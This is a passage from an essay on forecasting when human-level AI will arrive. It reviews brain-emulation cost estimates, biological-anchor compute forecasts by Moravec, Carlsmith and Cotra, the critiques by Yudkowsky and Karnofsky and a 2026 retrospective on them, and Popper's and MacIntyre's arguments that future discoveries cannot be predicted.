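He thinks the neuroscience is the hardest part to estimate, and most likely impossible to estimate. The usual method is to ask how long similar projects took, but nobody will know which projects were similar until they have learned a great deal about the problem, and by then the estimate will be of little use. He calls the model's inputs "the author's own guesses" and says readers should be very skeptical of its predictions.

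The model still helps show how the warning people would get depends on which technology arrives last. Hardware arrived last in 56% of the model's futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If hardware is last, researchers will already have working emulations of small animals and can track computers as they approach the power needed to emulate a human brain. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly after a long period in which the field seemed to make no progress.

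### What a human copy might cost

Schons, writing more recently, thinks the main difficulty is getting the data to set the model's parameters, not the computing. If he's right, the date depends mostly on the inputs that Sandberg had to guess.

Schons gives prices for part of the data. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent fly maps have cost about $100. A $1 billion budget would allow about $10 per neuron for a mouse and about one cent for a human. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched than fly neurons, so checking one can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Checking alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. To fit the budget, the price would have to fall at least a hundredfold for a mouse and a hundred-thousandfold for a human, if human neurons are no harder to check.

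A fall like that isn't absurd. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that checking a whole mouse brain map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the project would take up to 17 years. Schons now sees a path to the map in about five years for $100 million. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue about twentyfold so that ordinary light microscopes can trace the neurons. Another is a set of protein labels that gives each neuron its own color. The third is tracing software from Google that cuts human checking by a factor of about 80. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain for $100 million, and elsewhere in the essay Schons estimates that the first map will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

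The older figure turned out to be too high, but that alone doesn't make it a bad upper bound. An upper bound fails when it is too low, which can happen if the estimate leaves something out.

Schons's estimate for the whole route starts with an accurate copy of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, which he thinks would cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human project could easily cost ten times as much, or hundreds of billions of dollars, and take 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay it to as late as the 2090s.

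Schons also estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion, which is more than his main figure for the whole emulation. The map estimate uses today's equipment costs, so both figures could be right if equipment gets much cheaper by the 2040s, but he doesn't show how much cheaper he expects it to be.

The wiring is also the part he is most confident about. Without full recordings of a mammal's brain, researchers would have to infer its activity from scans, an approach he calls speculative. He suggests studies costing tens of millions of dollars to find out how much data a mammal would need, but he can't estimate the cost of this stage itself. His first human emulation would also be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. His schedule doesn't include the time to educate it.

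He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much. Dozens of steps depend on earlier ones, chemical treatments can't be sped up, and people need years of practice to handle brain tissue well.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Past price of computing | Measured |
| Future price of computing | A curve fitted to past prices, and the choice of curve can move the median by about 50 years |
| Level of detail | A guess, based on opinion at the 2007 workshop |
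| Computing budget | A guess |
| Time to develop human brain scanning | A guess, by comparison with other large projects |
| Wiring cost per neuron for a worm or fly | Past projects |
| Wiring cost for a mouse | An estimate from partial maps and new methods |
| Wiring cost for a human | The mouse estimate multiplied by about 1,000 |
| Turning a scan into a working model | A guess about time from Sandberg, and no separate price from Schons |

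In a 2025 survey, *What are memories made of*, neuroscientists estimated when someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median dates were 2075 for a 10% chance and 2200 for a 90% chance.

Sandberg's main run implies a 60% chance of emulation by 2080, allowing for the possibility that it never arrives. The lower bound on the probability of human-level AI by the late 2070s is therefore near 10% or near 60%, depending on whose estimate one uses. The neuroscientists' answers are guesses too, but they suggest that Schons's date of the late 2040s is optimistic, as he says himself.

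### A short genome

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bounds the problem differently, without relying on brain scans. He argues that the brain's design can't be more complicated than the genome that produces it. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take roughly 800 million bytes to store at two bits each, but much of it is repetitive. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimated that only 23 million bytes would remain without the repetition, less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 his figure was about 50 million, according to The NESS (2010), a skeptics' society. The change makes little difference to his argument, since either figure is an ordinary size for a piece of software.

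This is largely right as a claim about size. An embryo grows a brain from the genome, with help from the egg, the womb and the laws of physics. A complete description of a newborn's brain therefore doesn't need to be longer than the genome plus a description of those other things. Describing them would add some length, but there is no obvious reason to think it would add an enormous amount.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome's length doesn't show how hard the brain is to understand. In Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he gave the example of the protein RHEB, which acts through several other proteins in a complicated chain. Nobody could have deduced this chain from RHEB's structure, so researchers had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others. In a second reply, Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*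 (2010), Myers complained that Kurzweil had never explained how anyone would reverse-engineer the brain.

By then they disagreed about less than it seemed. As The NESS pointed out, both accepted that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome, and Kurzweil said he had never claimed otherwise. They still disagreed about whether the genome shows that the brain's design is fairly simple.

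Even if it does, a short design can take a very long time to find. Anyone who knows a safe's 30-digit combination can write it down in under a minute, but a machine that tried a billion combinations per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all.

The genome does not offer an easy way around the search either. In principle, one could put it into a computer and simulate an embryo growing into a person. This route is complete and starts from a very small file, but it would probably require simulating the chemistry of a whole growing body, and simulating even one adult brain at the level of single molecules is out of reach.

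The genome's shortness doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to copy an adult brain. A scan has to measure the brain's wiring, which Kurzweil estimated contains a million times more information than the genome because growth and learning add so much. His argument from the genome's length does rule out the possibility that a design for human intelligence would be too long for any team to write, but it doesn't bound how long a team would take to find one.

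### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that Kurzweil's timetable was far too fast. In AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument starts from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of these was likely by 2045.

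His main reason was what he and Greaves called the complexity brake, the idea that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need for the next step. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the closer people look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes them contrasting the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They thought evolution had precisely shaped every brain structure for a particular job.

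Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave the emulation advocate's answer that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. But Allen and Greaves had already pointed out, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports, that a full diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. A modeler also has to know how the parts behave. Koene's complaint about system identification is much the same.

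Kurzweil replied that the genome, at 50 million bytes, is too small to describe every structure in the brain separately. He concluded that the brain must repeat a much smaller number of designs, and that researchers need to understand each design only once. He compared this to modeling a pancreas, where researchers can work out what one insulin-producing cell does and apply that to the others.

The arithmetic supports him on repetition. Fifty million bytes are 400 million bits, and spread over 86 billion neurons they come to

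4 × 10⁸ ÷ 8.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.005 bits per neuron

The genome can't specify each neuron individually. But neurons that start from the same design can become different as they grow and as a person learns, and a copy has to include those differences. Insulin-producing cells are probably much more interchangeable than neurons, so the pancreas is a rather favorable comparison.

The complexity brake doesn't provide a bound either. AI Impacts objects that Allen's argument includes no measure of how fast brain science is moving or how far it has to go, so slow progress doesn't show that the field will fall short by 2045. The evidence since then is mixed. Wiring maps have become far cheaper, which counts against a brake. Research on the worm fits Allen's argument better, because the more closely researchers studied its signals, the more they found that was missing from the wiring map.

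### Brain-inspired AI might come first

Some critics think nobody will finish a full copy of the brain, because partial knowledge of it will be enough to build human-level AI sooner. Tyler compares emulation to building aeroplanes with flapping wings. Birds showed engineers that flight was possible, but nobody learned to fly by scanning and copying one. He adds that engineers didn't design water filters by scanning kidneys, or the Hoover Dam by scanning a beaver dam.

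In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) distinguishes AI designed from scratch, AI that borrows some of the brain's principles, and emulation. He thinks brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding than emulation, which needs more detail and probably more computing. The same neuroscience helps with both, so Bostrom worries that a push toward emulation would produce brain-inspired AI first.

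We can expect this because an emulation needs every important part of the brain, including those hardest to measure, while a brain-inspired design needs only the parts that turn out to be useful. Modelers can also train a program to fill in missing parts, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system. With enough training, an incomplete model of a human brain might do a person's work without being a copy of anyone's brain.

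However, the builders would have to find out which parts were useful, and the microprocessor experiment suggests that this could be hard even with plenty of data. Eth also hopes that better tools could favor emulation, which he argues will probably need tiny probes that can study synapses in living brains. He thinks developing these probes would help emulation more than brain-inspired AI. But he also says they would speed up neuroscience generally, so it isn't clear how large the advantage would be.

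If brain-inspired AI came first, people who had predicted emulation would be wrong about the route, but emulation's lower bound on the probability of human-level AI by a given date would still hold. Human-level AI would have arrived sooner than the bound required. The combined probability from both routes is harder to calculate, because they share so much neuroscience that their chances aren't independent. An unexpectedly hard problem in understanding neurons could delay both.

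A brain-inspired design that looked promising but failed could draw money away from scanning and delay human-level AI beyond the date when a steady emulation project would have delivered it. The floor must therefore be based on the chance that people will keep funding emulation until it works, which may be much lower than the chance that it would work if they did.

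## Using the brain's computing power as a yardstick

A forecaster can also estimate how many operations per second the brain performs and ask when computers will be able to do as many. This doesn't require copying the brain, so nobody has to scan one or find out how a synapse learns. Forecasters call a quantity taken from biology for this purpose a biological anchor.

Using the brain's computing power as a yardstick takes much less work than emulation, but it lacks emulation's advantage, which is that a faithful copy of a brain should think because the original does. A computer that performs as many operations as a brain does nothing useful until somebody writes or trains the right program for it, so the forecaster needs a separate reason to expect that program to appear.

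### Scaling up from the retina

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traces his forecasts to the early 1970s, when he was trying to make a mainframe computer see in stereo and found it far too slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and only theory was missing. McCarthy joked that supplying it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec decided the bottleneck was speed and tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be to do a brain's work.

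For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, goes through the steps. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

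10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ operations per second

In 1988 Moravec scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. Ten years later he scaled it up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

Neither figure would be enough for an emulation. The higher figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that efficient programs would do the work of a thousand neurons together without imitating each one.

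To get a date, Moravec extended the historical fall in the price of computing. *Mind Children* projected a $10 million supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer with the same power by 2030. People often remember this as a forecast of human-level AI in about 2010, while Moravec later recalled it as a forecast of a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030.

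Supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations per second in the early 2000s, somewhat ahead of schedule, and human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had written in 1998 that nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to make one artificial person when millions of inexpensive natural ones were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. That makes the failure in 2010 less damaging, but it also means that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing researchers can afford to experiment with, which the brain's speed doesn't determine.

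### Carlsmith's four methods

The most careful attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, which may be more than the minimum required.

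He put most weight on counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thought the average neuron most plausibly fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to work out the effect of each spike at each synapse, the range runs from

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

to

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith argued that learning would plausibly also fit within this range. Other kinds of signaling may be important, but most are slower or less precise, so he expected them to add little to the total. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons is higher mainly because it includes updates to idle synapses.

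His second method was Moravec's, applied to more than one part of the brain. He pointed out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume or energy use. Estimates from the retina run from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a range too wide to be of much use.

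Carlsmith (2020) does the same for the visual cortex in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the work. An image-recognition network that uses 10⁹ operations per image would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images per second, about as many as a person can recognize. If matching people would take 100 times as much computation, and the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs for this calculation "very made-up".

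One of the other two methods uses physics. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This doesn't strictly limit the brain, which may not work by operations that erase bits as a computer's do. The other method compares how fast brains and supercomputers move information. It gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith had not checked those estimates.

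Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. In 2020 a $10,000 graphics processor could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the $1 billion Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, people already had computers fast enough for human-level AI in 2020 but didn't know how to write the software.

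### From running a brain to training one

Developers mostly create modern AI by training a neural network rather than writing the software by hand. They run the network on a huge number of examples and adjust it a little each time. Training takes far more computation than using the finished network. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

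His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the cost of training. She warned that her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) might contain errors and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not strictly the same target as human-level AI.

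She first estimated how fast the brain computes. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), she assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once per second and using one operation per firing, then added a tenfold margin to get 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Next she asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which the research organization Epoch AI summarizes along with the weight she gave each.

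| Anchor | What training is supposed to resemble | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, for tasks lasting minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, for tasks lasting days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
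| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor the least weight, although it sounds the most natural. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁵ operations in that time. Her median is a thousand times higher, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She also thought that such a low requirement would imply a substantial chance that models no bigger than the game-playing program AlphaStar were already transformative, which they weren't.

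For the neural network anchors she multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle quantity is the horizon, meaning how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For a question about one sentence, the sentence might be enough. For running a research project it might be months. Taking 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 10¹³ examples and a horizon of 3 × 10⁴ seconds (about eight hours) gives

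10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³³ FLOP

This is a tenth of her median for medium horizons, which is fairly close given that the horizon alone can vary by a factor of a billion. She used ranges instead of single values and considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm. This is the only anchor based on a process known to have produced human intelligence from nothing. But it counts only the computation in nervous systems, and rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment.

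Cotra's last step was to estimate when someone could afford the computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

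A rough version of the calculation fits on one line. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, some twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the middle of her range. If algorithms improve and prices fall by a factor of two every 2.5 years while spending doubles every two years, the computation effectively available doubles 1.3 times per year, or grows by a factor of 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5. Closing the gap then takes

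12 ÷ log₁₀(2.46) ≈ 31 years

which leads to 2051. This ignores the faster growth she expected before 2025 and the limits she set on later growth, but it shows where a date near 2050 comes from.

### Yudkowsky's missing function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this kind of forecast was worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote his objection as an imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988 and Open Philanthropy in 2020.

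He holds that the date depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Write H(t) for the available computing at time t, K(t) for knowledge, and R(K) for the computing required by people who know K. Human-level AI becomes possible at the first date when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

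Moravec could chart H, but nobody knows how to chart K, and almost nothing is known about R. In Yudkowsky's view, even a perfect chart of H therefore wouldn't tell us when human-level AI will arrive. Measuring the brain doesn't help, because it shows how much computing evolution's design uses, not how much our design will need.

Yudkowsky compares the method to forecasting AI from power consumption. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they would find the comparison of operations just as silly if they knew how differently brains and future AI use computation.

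Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, by assuming that the computation required would halve every two or three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against past progress. He argued that if it were right, someone with only pre-2017 methods should have been able to match the language model GPT-2 using about twice its computation. Someone with only 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go using 8 to 16 times the computation used by the program AlphaGo. He didn't believe either. In 2006 researchers couldn't usefully train networks more than a few layers deep, so more computing power wouldn't have helped much.

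This may be his best argument, because it points to a specific weakness. If old methods would need far more computation than Cotra's rate implies, algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed, or in jumps that an average rate doesn't describe.

Yudkowsky also has Open Philanthropy ask whether the calculation is at least a soft upper bound on the computation required. He answers that it would be one only if the method could produce human-level intelligence, which he doubts. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

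The imaginary Open Philanthropy then points out an inconsistency in Yudkowsky's position. He has also been saying that Cotra's estimate is predictably too high, because researchers will find methods that need less computing power, and an estimate that is predictably too high is an upper bound. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. He says that the biological estimate by itself provides very little information about the date and, separately, that Cotra's dates are too late given his own view of how AI research works.

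The revised position is consistent, but its second half now needs a separate argument. That half depends on how soon researchers will find better methods, and Yudkowsky says he is much less sure about when they will find them than about whether such methods exist.

His guess about GPT models is hard to judge. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 across the ten areas of cognition, so AI has kept improving past the point where he suspected scaling would stall. But his guess was about the exact design and training methods of the time, and developers have since added others, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

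### Bounding instead of pinpointing

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with much of this criticism and still found the forecast useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he grants that nobody will build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra describes, and that computing power probably isn't the only obstacle. Some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error, and some may lack training data. Unlike a climate model, which includes every major factor that could move the temperature, Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky doesn't read 2050 as the most likely year.

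Karnofsky reads it instead as evidence about when it would be surprising not to have transformative AI yet. If Cotra's trends hold, developers could afford almost any training run that anyone has imagined needing by 2060. They would also have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data, with a strong financial incentive to succeed. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all the animals in history have performed. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036 he said at least 10%, and had trouble sympathizing with anyone who said more than 50%.

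He didn't calculate these odds from the model. For example, he would normally take "mild surprise" to mean a 60 to 65% chance, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quotes Cotra to show that she had considered other routes. She argued that by the time the brute-force route is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or a cheaper one. That would make her probabilities too low, but other errors push them up. She therefore treated her median as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky also answers Yudkowsky's doubt about the upper bound, saying that the exact GPT design might not work but that something not too far from it is a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation.

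The two men disagree mostly about whether something like existing methods would work with enough computation, and measurements of the brain can't settle that. Karnofsky's bound rests largely on the judgment that researchers with abundant computing power, decades of time and strong incentives will probably solve whatever other problems remain. That seems reasonable, but it would be wrong if one of those problems were something that money and time don't reliably solve.

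He is also kinder to Moravec. He argues that if transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for its time, since most people then thought the subject could be ignored.

### What went wrong with the date

By 2026 forecasters had data to compare with Cotra's assumptions. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) concluded that her approach had held up surprisingly well but the date she forecast had not. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more computing power, as she expected, and she had roughly predicted the growth in spending on it and the fall in its price. But most forecasters were now discussing dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

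Alexander mainly blames one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient per year, but the measured rate was about 200%, meaning that each year's algorithms needed only a third of the computation that the previous year's did. She had written that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% per year, but she assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad task. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is fastest on hard tasks with much room for improvement.

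Alexander takes the growth rates from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives Davidson's median as 2043. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He also gives 3.6 as the measured yearly growth in computation before that adjustment, and multiplying this by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms gives roughly 10.7.

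The first 3.6 looks too high for Cotra's long-run assumptions, which multiply to about 2.5, and the difference matters quite a lot. The higher figure may still fit the faster growth she expected before 2025.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Source of the rate | Years to close a gap of 10¹² | Change if the requirement is off by a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's long-run trends | 31 | 7.7 years |
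| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 22 | 5.4 years |
| 5.6-fold | Cotra's trends with the measured rate for algorithms | 16 | 4.0 years |
| 10.7-fold | Alexander's figure for the measured total | 12 | 2.9 years |

Counting from 2020, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date from about 2051 to 2036, and using the full measured growth rate moves it to about 2032. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, gave 2030. By comparison, a thousandfold error in the computation required would have moved Cotra's date by less than eight years. She and her critics spent a great deal of effort on the anchors, but the growth rate affected the date more.

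We can't assume that 10.7-fold growth will last for 12 years, because it would require about three million times as much actual computing. If prices keep halving every 2.5 years, hardware will become only 25 times cheaper, so a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost about $120 billion at the end. Cotra capped spending for this reason.

The faster growth also makes Karnofsky's bounds harder to defend. Anyone whose median is now 2030 puts the probability of AI by 2036 above 50%, a view he found hard to sympathize with. His reasoning works better against late dates than early ones, since plentiful computing power makes it surprising if AI takes very long, but not if it comes soon.

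Alexander thinks the episode counts in favor of forecasting, because correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast in 2020 that still looked good six years later. He adds that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but that the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted hasn't appeared. The main surprise was that, from about 2024, AI models improved when they computed for longer before answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as a new paradigm.

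Critics of this verdict reply that the change is just the sort Yudkowsky had in mind, because it broke the link between training computation and ability that Cotra relied on. One answer is that extra computing at the time of use soon becomes expensive, so it adds little compared with the enormous growth in training computation. It is unclear how big a change must be to count as a new paradigm, and Yudkowsky didn't specify this in advance.

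The critics also argue that the method was unsound even where its numbers turned out well. Rough estimates often work because independent errors partly cancel. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by about

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

and not by the full 2⁵ = 32. But this requires every guess to be roughly right. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind them is bad, and critics see the evolution anchor as a sign that it was, since it is hard to believe that counting the computations of nematodes reveals much about the cost of building AI. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out. Using only the most plausible one, a human-sized brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result, though he admits that this may have been luck.

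Fast growth in computing may explain why the anchors mattered so little. At 10.7-fold growth a year, even a millionfold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by only about six years. A bad yardstick therefore does the forecast little harm, but the brain also contributed little to it, since a guess within a factor of a million would have done nearly as well. If human-level AI needs an idea that no amount of computing can replace, however, no growth rate can be used to predict when it will arrive.

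*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a successor, Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", that does not use biology at all. The approach estimates an upper bound on the computation needed to train human-level AI from scaling laws, the measured relationships between neural networks' performance and the computation used to train them. Because these laws come from the kind of system being forecast, they are a more relevant yardstick than the brain, but a forecaster still has to assume that they will hold all the way to human-level AI.

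## The claim that no one can know in advance

We can't use trends in computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive if building it requires an idea that nobody has had. Many critics think it does, and they think nobody can foresee such ideas. But they mean at least three different things by this.

Someone could refute the claim that nobody now knows what human-level AI requires by writing a list tomorrow that turned out to be right. The claim that nobody can know until human-level AI is nearly built is much stronger, because it covers every list that anyone might write before then. Whether anyone can know the date is a separate question. The townspeople with the stone bridge knew how to build their own but not when it would open. A midwife can say roughly when a baby will be born without knowing what the embryo's cells have to do, because so many other babies have been born before.

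Foreseeing what a discovery will be is also different from foreseeing that someone will make it, or when. A patient waiting for a blood test knows that she will learn the result on Friday, but she can't know today what it will be.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the view that social scientists should aim to predict history, and can do so by discovering its laws or rhythms. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition, puts the argument in five statements:

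1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no science of history that resembles theoretical physics and supports historical predictions.
5. So historicists have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

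Nearly everything depends on statement 2. Popper first defends it informally by arguing that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this line and argues that if somebody in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

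Popper considers this sound but doesn't call it a proof. His proof, which he published elsewhere and describes as complicated, is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. It gets the answer only after the event. In a simplified case, a computer will finish a long calculation at noon and has no quicker way of doing it. If someone asks it at eleven what it will print, it has to do the calculation to find out, and that takes until noon. Popper extends the result to groups of predictors that predict one another, and so to whole societies.

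The computer's owner still knows that it will print something, and when. Popper's proof is about the content of future results, so it doesn't rule out foreseeing by other means whether and when a discovery will happen. Popper also accepts that economists can predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions, and he rules out historical predictions only as far as the growth of knowledge may affect the events. This second limit doesn't help much with human-level AI, which presumably depends on the growth of knowledge more than almost anything else does.

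Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that statement 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam because nobody can know an answer they don't know, even though a well-prepared student might know them all. The article grants that the future probably holds many surprises, but bases this on past experience, not logic.

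The objection seems right. Popper's argument implies that if human-level AI needs an unknown idea, nobody can state that idea beforehand. But it can't show that human-level AI needs one, so it can't refute advocates of brain emulation, who say that no new idea about intelligence is needed.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man struggles to describe a hub, spokes and a rim. He then realizes that he has just invented the wheel by describing it, which makes his prediction false.

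In *Tempering predictions of progress*, Ballor quotes MacIntyre's general conclusion that predicting a radically new concept is "itself conceptually incoherent", since the prediction would have to spell out the concept. Ballor compares this with a speech in which Bill Gates foresaw advances in speech recognition, touch screens and tablets that read handwriting. He grants that most of these were new combinations of existing concepts, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to them. Gates's predictions have since proved fairly accurate, as phones and tablets show.

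The story works because the prophet describes the invention by its design. He could have said, without revealing a design, that within ten years someone would find a way to move a dead mammoth without carrying it. He might have been wrong about the ten years, but the prediction would have made sense. Mises Wire mentions that people in the early twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a television set. "Human-level AI" likewise specifies what the machine can do, but not how. So MacIntyre's argument, like Popper's, applies only to predictions of a discovery's content.

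People can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery if it needs no new concept. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) recounts how two scientists independently predicted an eighth planet in 1846. Everyone already knew what a planet was, and astronomers found Neptune close to where the calculations put it.

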